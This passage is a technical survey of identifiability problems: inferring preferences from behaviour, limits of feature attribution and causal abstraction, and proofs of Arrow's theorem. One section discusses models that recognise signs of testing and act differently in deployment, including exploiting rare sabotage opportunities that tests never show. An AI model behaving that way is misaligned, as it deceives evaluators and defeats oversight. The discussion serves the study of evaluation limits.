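All three produce π exactly. Under the second pair, people want to do whatever they do, so a beginner who blunders and loses at chess wanted to make every one of those moves. The proof that these pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be has two parts:

1. From any pair (p, R) that fits, a short program can compute the policy by applying p to R. So K(π) is at most slightly larger than K(p, R).
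2. From π, a short program can build each degenerate pair. So the complexity of each degenerate pair is at most slightly larger than K(π).

Each degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Every pair (p, R) also has a reversed partner (−p, −R), where −p negates the reward function it receives and then applies p. The two minus signs cancel, so the partner gives the same policy and takes only a few more symbols to describe. Simplicity thus barely distinguishes a sensible account of someone's preferences from its opposite.

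"Slightly" and "barely" depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the program "0" produces the correct pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a *reasonable* one, in which the operations in the proof add at most c symbols, for some intuitively small c. They call these results semi-formal because there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

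The constant c also matters because the standard way to turn complexity into probability gives each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. A difference of 20 bits therefore changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The proof allows a strong preference among the pairs that fit, but gives no reason to expect that preference to favour the right one. For example, a language with a shorter word for "maximise" than for "minimise" would favour the tea-lover over the tea-hater, regardless of which one the person is.

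Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on qualitative grounds, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, between people and with the order of the questions. A reasonable pair has to include all these details, which the policy alone doesn't determine. The conjecture seems plausible, but a proof would need a definition of "reasonable", and finding one would solve much of the problem.

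Other measures of simplicity also fail to exclude some degenerate pairs. Counting running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's doesn't exclude the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but not others, such as one whose planner is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

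### When the planner is known

The problem is much milder if we know how the person turns rewards into actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of a reward function from behaviour, usually assumes that the person is rational apart from random noise. Economists developed almost the same method under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the standard versions of the two are one model. In it, a person in situation s takes action a with probability

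π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the reward r(s, a) plus the value of what comes afterwards, which the model multiplies by a *discount factor* β between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance.

Even then, the behaviour does not fix the reward function. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and define a new reward

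r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected value of Φ in the next situation. This change is called *potential shaping*. The person receives Φ(s) on leaving a situation and pays Φ(s′) for entering the next one. Each payment comes back, with the discount taken into account, one step later. Over the long run only the starting value Φ(s₀) remains, and no choice of actions can change that. So Q(s, a) rises by Φ(s) for every action a in situation s, and since only differences between actions affect the probabilities, the policy stays the same.

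Kang states that potential shaping is the only ambiguity. For fixed β and a fixed environment, two bounded reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The result goes back to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to very general sets of situations and actions, including infinite ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In that version, the person's observed behaviour also does not determine the rewards for cases that never come up.

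With ten situations and three actions, a reward function has 30 numbers, but a policy has only 20 free numbers because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The policy leaves ten numbers undetermined, which are the values of Φ, one for each situation.

RLHF has a simple version of the same ambiguity. Its model of people's comparisons uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to the same prompt changes none of the predictions. The model also rules out an anti-rational person, so RLHF's conclusions about what people want depend partly on the data and partly on this model of how they choose.

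### Which ambiguities matter

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguities in how we write down a reward function from those that further experiments can remove. For a perfectly rational agent, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four situations lead to the same behaviour in every environment. They differ only in their unit and zero point, like temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, so this ambiguity is harmless. In the noisy model, the unit does affect behaviour, because larger differences in reward make a person's choices more consistent.

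Potential shaping is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose β is 0.9, and turning left in a hallway leads to a kitchen that the person always leaves after one step. Setting Φ to 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere subtracts 9 from the reward for turning left and adds 10 to the reward for any action in the kitchen. The two changes cancel, since 10 units one step later are worth 9 now. If the person moves to a house where turning left leads to the bathroom, the altered reward function still subtracts 9 for turning left but no longer adds 10 on the next step. It then predicts the wrong behaviour, and an assistant that relied on it would give the wrong help.

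Observing the person in both houses would expose the error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward function up to a constant. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of them. However, if the agent is perfectly rational, no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

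When several reward functions fit the observed behaviour, economists often choose one by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each situation. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, whose cost is known. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do under a new policy. Both views are right, because the assumption doesn't affect how well the model describes behaviour in the same environment but can greatly affect its predictions for a new one. Some predictions about new environments are the same for every reward function that fits, so a wrong assumption doesn't affect them.

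Observing an agent in more environments can't remove the ambiguity about its planner, because reversing both the planner and the reward function produces the same behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone can't supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

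Evidence about how a person reasons might help identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read the algorithm in her head, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know what its variables stand for, which again requires interpretation.

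Weaker assumptions than near-perfect rationality may sometimes be enough to infer a person's reward function. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who makes poor choices at first and improves with experience. They prove guarantees for this inference in some settings and show that no guarantee is possible in others.

### Acting while several goals still fit

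One response to the remaining ambiguity is to choose among the reward functions that fit by some further criterion. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that may change over time and give an algorithm that always finds an explanation with the fewest changes, in a reasonable amount of time. Simplicity can be useful here because the planner is fixed, which excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. It is still an assumption that the person's real preferences change as rarely as possible.

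Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider the whole *feasible set*, the set of all reward functions that fit the evidence. For each possible action, they find the largest loss it could cause under any reward function in the set, then choose the action for which this loss is smallest. They point out that most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward function from the set and act as if it were correct.

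Suppose we learn that the tea drinker either loves tea, with rewards of 1 for tea and −1 for coffee, or mildly dislikes it, with rewards of −0.2 for tea and 0.2 for coffee. If we serve tea with probability q and coffee otherwise, the average loss relative to serving the preferred drink is 2(1 − q) in the first case and 0.4q in the second. The worst-case loss is smallest when these are equal, at q = 5/6, where it is 1/3. The worst-case loss is 0.4 if we always serve tea and 2 if we always serve coffee.

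Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task. It shows whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given purpose. If it is too large, the assistant needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Computing it can be hard, and their algorithm covers only the task of estimating how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward function.

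The method also needs a model of how the evidence depends on the reward function, such as the assumption that the person acts optimally or nearly so. If every planner is possible, behaviour excludes no reward function, so the feasible set contains all of them. By the bound of Everitt and colleagues, even the most cautious policy then risks at least half the maximum regret.

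## Testing and explaining models when several accounts fit

A person's preferences are hidden, but the developers of an AI model can run it as often as they like and read every number inside it. Several accounts of the model still fit the evidence, because tests cover only finitely many inputs and an explanation covers only a small part of what happens inside the model.

### Tests that a model can recognise

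Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that passing a finite set of tests does not show how a model behaves everywhere else. A hypothesis here is a complete account of what the model would do after every possible history of inputs and outputs. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
- Some hypotheses describe models that react to signs of testing, such as a typical style of prompt.
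- At least two hypotheses agree on all the tested histories and differ on others.

Therefore, no test on those histories can distinguish the two hypotheses. The tests identify only a set of hypotheses that all predict the same results.

The third assumption, richness, contains nearly the whole conclusion. It supplies the two hypotheses, and the proof adds only that equal behaviour on the tests gives equal test results. The proof does not use the second assumption. A model with no concept of a test also satisfies the third assumption if it answers one untested question badly. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility.

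A model's ability to recognise tests weakens statistical guarantees more than the fact that several hypotheses fit the results. Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 requests at random from real use, and the model handles all of them safely. If it behaves the same way in tests as in use, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one request in a thousand. Many hypotheses about the model still fit, but under all of them it rarely fails. If the model can recognise the tests, the same result puts no limit on how often it fails in real use.

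Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that must cross a bridge near lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. All three pass, although a few tests without guardrails would expose the last two.

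Making tests look more like real use shrinks the set of hypotheses that fit. The paper uses the amount of information in the signs of testing to bound how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. For example, if the only sign is a yes-or-no cue that is right 55 percent of the time, the probability of any action can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. Even that difference may be too large if the action is disastrous. If an opportunity for sabotage arises in one real task in a thousand and never in a test, it carries very little information about testing, but a model could exploit it every time.

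Evidence from inside the model might also distinguish between the accounts, as reading Alice's mind would in the poker example, but more than one interpretation can fit that evidence too.

### Attributions that fit opposite behaviour

*Feature attribution* gives each feature of an input a number for its contribution to the model's output. A bank might use it to tell a loan applicant whether a higher credit score would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that compare the output for one case with the average output over a *baseline*, such as the training data or an all-black image. They consider methods with two properties:

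- A method is *complete* if the attributions for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output over the baseline.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

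If a model uses only the credit score, the two properties imply that the score's attribution equals the output for the applicant minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the applicant's score is 600 and the baseline is a single person with a score of 300. Models A and B both give a 50 percent chance of approval at 600 and a 30 percent chance at 300, so the attribution is 0.2 in both. But near 600, A's output rises with the score while B's falls, so a slightly higher score would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Raising A's output at 300 to 70 percent would also change its attribution from 0.2 to −0.2 without changing its behaviour near 600.

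The general proof does the same for any two patterns of behaviour near the case. It assumes that the possible models include ones that follow either pattern there and consist of straight pieces elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can. Then, as with any two worlds that produce the same evidence, no rule that relies only on the attribution can beat a coin toss in the worst case. This assumption builds in less of the conclusion than Santos-Grueiro's, because it does not mention attributions. Any short summary of a model will be the same for some pair of different models, but it is surprising that the pair can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about.

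A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. One of their examples uses curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. With n = 2 and a baseline equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the attribution at x = 1 is 0.36a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31 percent of the time. In all those cases, someone who reads the negative attribution as "increasing x lowers the output" would be wrong.

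They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. The tasks were to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, such as its slope there, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

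The competing accounts are easy to tell apart here, because anyone who can compute these attributions can also run the model on slightly changed inputs. If there is a known limit on how steep the model can be, a large change in output must extend over a stretch of inputs, so enough random queries will find it. In an example with the ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The same limit does not make the attributions reliable, although the slope is enough for very small changes, and all the usual methods give the right answer if the whole model is linear.

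### Rankings that change with retraining

Attributions can also differ between models that developers train in the same way. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask for a ranking of features by importance with three properties:

- It is *faithful* if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in a model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
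- It is *complete* if it puts one feature of every pair above the other. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.

They assume that two models, f and f′, put some pair of features j and k in opposite orders. In f, j has the higher attribution, and in f′, k does. No ranking can then have all three properties:

1. By completeness, the ranking puts one of the two features first. Say it is j.
2. By stability, it also puts j first for f′.
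3. By faithfulness to f′, it must put k first.
4. It cannot do both. If it had put k first, the same argument would apply to f.

If two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single strict order agrees with both, whether or not the models are equally good. It is harder to show that equally good models do disagree, and Caraker and colleagues use a twin construction to do so. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping them changes nothing about how they relate to each other or to the outcome. Swapping the two inputs of any model then gives another model with the same accuracy and the two attributions exchanged. Unless the attributions were equal, the two models rank the features in opposite orders.

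Correlation between features is not enough to make their importance rankings unstable. If an outcome depends only on income, and education is merely correlated with income, accurate models may all rank income first. Still, unstable rankings seem to be common. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

How to break the tie depends on what the ranking is for. A lender that has to explain a decision in terms of the model it used can name that model and give up stability across retraining. A scientist who wants to know which features such models generally rely on can average the attributions over many retrained models. By the paper's formula, this takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference between two features' attributions and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If σ is three times Δ, this comes to 25 models.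 If the features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough. The ranking should then report a tie, which gives up completeness.

The paper comes with 305 theorems checked by the proof checker Lean. They rely on 16 axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The four-line theorem uses none of these axioms and needs only the assumption that two models disagree.

The checking rules out gaps between the stated assumptions and the conclusions. Translating the work into Lean also exposed two logical inconsistencies in an earlier set of axioms. To show that the final set is consistent, Caraker and colleagues constructed an example that satisfies all 14 of its axioms about models and features. The total of 305 is a poor measure of depth, however, because only 80 of the proofs have five or more lines. The rest are definitions, repackaged results and single steps.

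Lean cannot check whether an axiom is true of real models. One axiom states how often a series of decision trees uses each of two features with correlation ρ. Lean verifies the paper's proof that, given this axiom, the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other. At a correlation of 0.95, the ratio should be 10.26. In the paper's experiments, the favoured feature was used only 1.3 to 2.6 times as often as the other, depending on the depth of the trees, so Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide. Lean also does not check the prose. The introduction credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

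### Finding an algorithm inside a network

Some researchers try to explain a network by finding the algorithm it carries out. One example task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers.

Researchers can use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network works like this. They pick out the part of its internal state that is supposed to hold the first answer, replace it with the same part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

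The first answer is rarely stored in a few neurons of its own. Researchers therefore apply a reversible map to the activations of a layer, the numbers its neurons produce, and look for the answer in some of the coordinates that result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if every reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under four further assumptions. There are at most as many inputs as whole numbers. Different inputs always lead to different states in every layer. Every layer has states that lead to each possible output. Finally, the network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. The proof works layer by layer:

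1. The state of a layer reveals the input, so the map can work out the algorithm's intermediate answers itself and write them into chosen coordinates.
2. Replacing some coordinates may give a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any unused state of the layer, so it picks one that leads to the output the algorithm requires.
3. Unused states never run out, because the inputs and replacements can be listed one by one, while each output has a continuous region of states that lead to it.

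The map alone produces the fit, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is. Allowing every map doesn't make the conclusion obvious, as assuming that two models disagree does, because the map has to give the right output after every replacement, not just on ordinary inputs.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn maps from data. They compared the identity map, which uses the neurons as they are, with linear maps and with non-linear maps in the form of reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs, they used a small network with three layers, which was more than 99 percent accurate without any replacements:

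- The identity map generally did worst.
- Linear maps fitted the natural algorithm well in the early layers, but their accuracy dropped substantially in the third.
- Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three layers. They also reached over 80 percent on a network with random weights that had learned nothing.

All three kinds of map stayed at about 50 percent for a different algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

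They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100 percent on untrained models of every size. With the largest model, a complex enough map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end of training. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

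The non-linear maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences were different from those used to learn the maps. The maps had apparently learned how to handle particular names, not where the model stores the structure of a sentence.

### Limits on the map

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some map from an object's physical states to the program's states, then running a program is trivial. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must also affect one another in the way the program requires. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues threatens this reply too, because the constructed maps respect cause and effect.

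Geiger and colleagues accept the result for a minimal notion of *implementation*. A map that gives the right output after every replacement lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such map explains the network. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. If we explain a child's ability to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the natural algorithm, we expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. An arbitrary map gives no reason to expect this kind of generalization, since it may work only for the inputs used to build it.

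They add that the required maps are too complicated for even reversible neural networks to learn, but this is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. Maps for the other algorithms could be learned even on untrained networks, so practical difficulty does little to rule such maps out.

Allowing only linear maps rules out most of the artificial fits, and there is some reason to think later layers can easily use information in linear form. But if no linear map fits, the network may still use the algorithm and store its intermediate answers non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store symbols this way, though they know of no large pretrained language model in which anyone has found an algorithm's variable stored non-linearly.

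Researchers can test a map by using it to predict behavior on new inputs, without assuming that the map is linear. Geiger and colleagues describe a study of models that decide whether a price lies between two numbers. The researchers located the relevant variables with linear maps and could then predict how well the models would do on altered versions of the task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

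## Arrow's theorem and the pivotal voter

Suppose we knew exactly what every person wanted. A system that acts for all of them would still have to combine their preferences, and Arrow's theorem limits how it can do so. Arrow considered rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and return one ranking for the group. Any of these rankings may contain ties. A *profile* is a list with one ranking for each voter. The theorem has four requirements:

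- *Unrestricted preferences*: the rule returns a result for every possible profile.
- *Transitivity*: if the group ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then it ranks a at least as high as c.
- *Unanimity*: if every voter strictly prefers a to b, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): the group's ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

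If there are at least three options and finitely many voters, every rule that meets all four requirements has a *dictator*, a voter whose strict preferences the group always shares. The other voters can affect the group's ranking only where the dictator is indifferent.

### Majority rule and the Borda count

Majority rule, which ranks a above b if more voters prefer a to b than b to a, fails transitivity. The Marquis de Condorcet published the problem in 1785, and three voters are enough to show it:

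| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | b | c |
| Second | b | c | a |
| Third | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Majority preference is therefore a cycle, and whichever option wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other option. In larger cycles, this majority can be larger. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) gives an example with six voters and six options in which, whichever option wins, five of the six voters prefer the same other option.

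The Borda count always returns a transitive ranking but fails IIA. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third, and the group ranks the options by their totals. Suppose two voters rank the options b, a, c and two others rank them a, c, b. Then a gets 6 points, b gets 4 and c gets 2. If all four voters now swap a and c, the totals are 6 for c, 4 for b and 2 for a. The group now ranks c above b, although no voter has changed how they rank b and c relative to each other.

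### The proof

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) finds the dictator by changing ballots one at a time. The proof relies on the lemma that if every voter ranks b first or last, the group must also rank b first or last, even if the voters are evenly split.

1. Suppose instead that the group ranks some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some third option c.
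2. Let every voter move c above a. Since b is at one end of every ballot, they can do this without changing how anyone ranks b against a or c. The rule must accept the new profile, because preferences are unrestricted.
3. By IIA, the group still ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. By transitivity, it ranks a at least as high as c.
4. By unanimity, it ranks c above a, which is a contradiction.

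The lemma rules out compromises like the one in the Borda example, where b is first on two ballots and last on the other two, and the group ranks it in the middle.

Suppose every voter puts b last. By unanimity, the group puts b last too. The voters then move b to the top of their ballots, one at a time in numbered order, and change nothing else. Once they have all done so, the group puts b first, again by unanimity. Since there are finitely many voters, one of them must be the first whose move changes the group's placement of b. Call this voter n*, the pivotal voter. By the lemma, the group must rank b either first or last, so n*'s move takes b from last place to first.

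The next step shows that n* decides every pair that excludes b. Take two such options, a and c, and suppose n* prefers a to c. The argument compares three profiles:

| Profile | Voters before n* | Voter n* | Voters after n* | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, just before the flip | b first | b last | b last | b last |
| II, just after the flip | b first | b first | b last | b first |
| III | b first | a, then b, then the rest | b last | a above b, b above c |

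In profile III, the other voters may rank a and c however they like. Every voter orders a and b as in profile I, where the group put b last, so by IIA the group ranks a above b. Every voter orders b and c as in profile II, where the group put b first, so by IIA the group ranks b above c. By transitivity, the group ranks a above c. By IIA, the same holds in every profile where n* prefers a to c, because the other voters' rankings of a and c were arbitrary.

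That leaves the pairs that include b, such as a and b. If we repeat the argument with c in place of b, we get a voter who decides every pair that excludes c, including a and b. The group reversed its ranking of a and b between profiles I and II, and only n* changed their ballot, so that voter must be n*.

### Strategic voting

Suppose four voters put a first, four put b first, and a ninth ranks c first, b second and a third. The option with the most first places wins, and a wins ties. If the ninth voter votes honestly, a wins. The ninth voter prefers b to a, and can make b win by putting it first.

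The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, concerns voting rules that pick a single winner from at least three options, accept every profile of strict rankings and let each option win for some profile. If no voter can ever get a better result under such a rule by misreporting their preferences, the rule has a dictator, whose first choice always wins.

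This theorem doesn't assume IIA, but the proof can instead use the condition that voters never gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose a voter changes their ballot and the winner changes from a to x. If the old ballot was honest, the change can't have helped the voter, so the old ballot ranks a above x. If the new ballot is honest, changing back can't help either, so the new ballot ranks x above a. A winner therefore keeps winning unless some voter moves another option above it.

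With this substitute, the search for a pivotal voter works as before. Everyone starts with a first and b last, so a wins. The voters then raise b on one ballot after another until b wins, and the voter whose ballot changes the winner turns out to be the dictator. Reny (2001) uses this method to give identical proofs of the two theorems side by side, after substituting a form of unanimity for the condition that every option can win. Gibbard's own proof was less direct and relied on Arrow's theorem. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) also derives the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's, in a computer-checked version of Geanakoplos's argument.

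### Where the pattern breaks

The lemma needs a third option to move, so it does not apply when there are only two. In that case, majority rule meets all of Arrow's requirements. WhyDoMath's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* points out that plurality voting, the Borda count, instant runoff and approval voting all reduce to majority rule when there are two candidates and an odd number of voters.

Majority rule also works for more options if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. For example, if people who share an office choose between 19, 21 and 23 degrees, nobody with single-peaked preferences puts 21, the middle option, last. This rules out Condorcet's cycle, in which each of the three options is last on one of the ballots. With an odd number of voters, the majority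 ranking is always transitive, and the median voter's favourite comes first. The proof fails in the second step of the lemma because some voters cannot make the required change to their ballots. If b is 19 degrees, a is 21 and c is 23, a voter whose favourite is 19 cannot move c above a.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also does not apply when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the office always chooses the median of the reported favourite temperatures. Someone who wants a temperature below the median can change the result only by reporting one above it, which makes the office even warmer.

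The proof also needs finitely many voters. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, notes that most proofs of Arrow's theorem either look for a pivotal voter or shrink a *decisive* set of voters, one whose members determine the group's preference whenever they agree. Under Arrow's conditions, splitting a decisive set in two leaves one part decisive. With finitely many voters, repeated splitting ends with a single person, the dictator. With infinitely many, the splitting may never end, and Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that some rules meet every requirement without a dictator. Under such a rule, no finite set of voters is decisive. If voters 1, 2, 3 and so on raise b one at a time, the group still ranks b last after every step, so no voter is pivotal.

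This exception has little practical use. H. Reiju Mihara later proved that a dictator is again unavoidable if an algorithm must be able to determine how the group ranks any two options.

A more useful exception comes from ballots that show how strongly people feel. Suppose voters score each option from 0 to 10 and the group ranks the options by total score. This rule produces a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the group's ranking of a and b depends only on their scores. Arrow's theorem does not apply to the rule because the rule uses more than the voters' rankings. The lemma fails because a voter who moves c above a must change the score of at least one of them, which can change how the group ranks that option against b even if no voter's ranking of the two changes.

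But the scores must be comparable between people. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility returns if the result has to stay the same whenever one voter stretches or shifts their own scale. Stretching and shifting can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order, so only the order of two options on each ballot can affect how the group ranks them. Someone therefore has to decide that one person's 10 means as much as another's. Voters can also still vote strategically by exaggerating their scores.

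### Proofs by computer search

*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) proves Arrow's theorem for strict rankings without looking for a pivotal voter. Tang and Lin show that if any rule met the requirements without a dictator, there would also be such a rule for two voters and three options. They then use a computer to check that no such rule exists for that smaller case.

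To remove an option, Tang and Lin put it last on every ballot, apply the rule and delete the option from the result. The smaller rule still satisfies unanimity and IIA, but it might have a dictator even if the original rule had none. If the original rule has no dictator and there are at least four options, at least one option can be removed without creating a dictator. Suppose instead that removing any one option leaves a dictator. Any two of the smaller rules share at least two options, so they must have the same dictator. Every pair of options appears in one of the smaller rules, so this voter would also be a dictator under the original rule. To remove a voter, they make one voter copy another's ballot. The proof that at least one choice of voters leaves no dictator is longer, and several of its cases end in a cycle like Condorcet's.

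Two voters and three options give 36 profiles and 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸, far too many to check one by one. Unanimity and IIA reduce these to 64 candidates. For each of the three pairs of options, unanimity settles the result when the voters agree. They can disagree in two ways, and in each case the rule can rank either option higher, which makes six binary choices. Tang and Lin's program found in less than a second that only two of the 64 candidates always give a transitive ranking. The dictator is the first voter in one and the second voter in the other.

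A machine search gives less insight into why there is a dictator than Geanakoplos's argument, but it is easier to adapt to other requirements. Tang and Lin used the same method for two other impossibility theorems, the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem and one of Sen's. They also listed all the rules for the small case that satisfy IIA alone. There were few enough to examine one by one, which led them to a new theorem that includes Arrow's as a special case.

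Later researchers mostly wrote the requirements as logical formulas and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make all the formulas true at once. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, list results of this kind on fair division, matching markets and the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting. These searches slow down sharply as the number of voters grows. In one SAT study of Condorcet's paradox, the largest elections had 12 voters. A result for a small electorate extends to larger ones only if someone proves a reduction like Tang and Lin's.

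Berker and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing individual voters with the share of the electorate that casts each possible ballot, so one calculation covers electorates of every size. They studied elections in which voters approve or disapprove of each candidate and the winners form a committee. A committee is *core-stable* if no group of voters would all prefer another committee small enough to fit within the group's fair share of the seats. They found that a core-stable committee always exists when there are at most seven candidates. Another team has since proved this for any number of candidates. Zilberstein and colleagues cite that work as an example of generative AI's growing success with open conjectures about voting.

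Zilberstein and colleagues apply the same method to Condorcet's paradox. They look for a committee, rather than a single winner, such that for every outside option, fewer than half the voters prefer it to all the committee's members. Two members are sometimes too few, and other researchers have proved that five are always enough. No one yet knows whether three or four are always enough. The new calculations show that three are enough in every election with at most eight options, however many people vote.

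### Arrow's theorem and Gödel's

Since Arrow's and Gödel's theorems both show that reasonable requirements conflict, some researchers have suspected a deeper connection. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, try to make it precise with what they call a *self-reference system*. It has four parts:

| Part | In arithmetic | In voting |
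|---|---|---|
| Expressions | Formulas | Profiles |
| Constants | Numbers | Rankings, plus a symbol for a complete cycle |
| Encoding, from expressions to constants | The code number of a formula | The voting rule |
| Application, from an expression and a constant to an expression | Put the number into the formula | Merge the ranking into voter i's ballot |

The definition places no conditions on the two maps, so it covers much more than logic and voting. For example, the expressions could be people and the constants birthdays. The encoding would give each person's birthday, and the application could return the same person whatever the date. The fact that two theorems fit the definition is therefore weak evidence that they are connected.

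Livson and Prokopenko prove that, in these systems, voter i is a dictator exactly if every profile is a fixed point, meaning that merging the group's ranking into voter i's ballot leaves the profile unchanged. Merging two rankings keeps only the strict preferences they share, so voter i's ballot stays the same exactly if the group shares all of i's strict preferences. A dictator is by definition a voter for whom this holds in every profile. Livson and Prokopenko designed the rule for profiles that produce a cycle to fit this result, stipulating that merging any ranking with the cycle symbol gives a complete tie.

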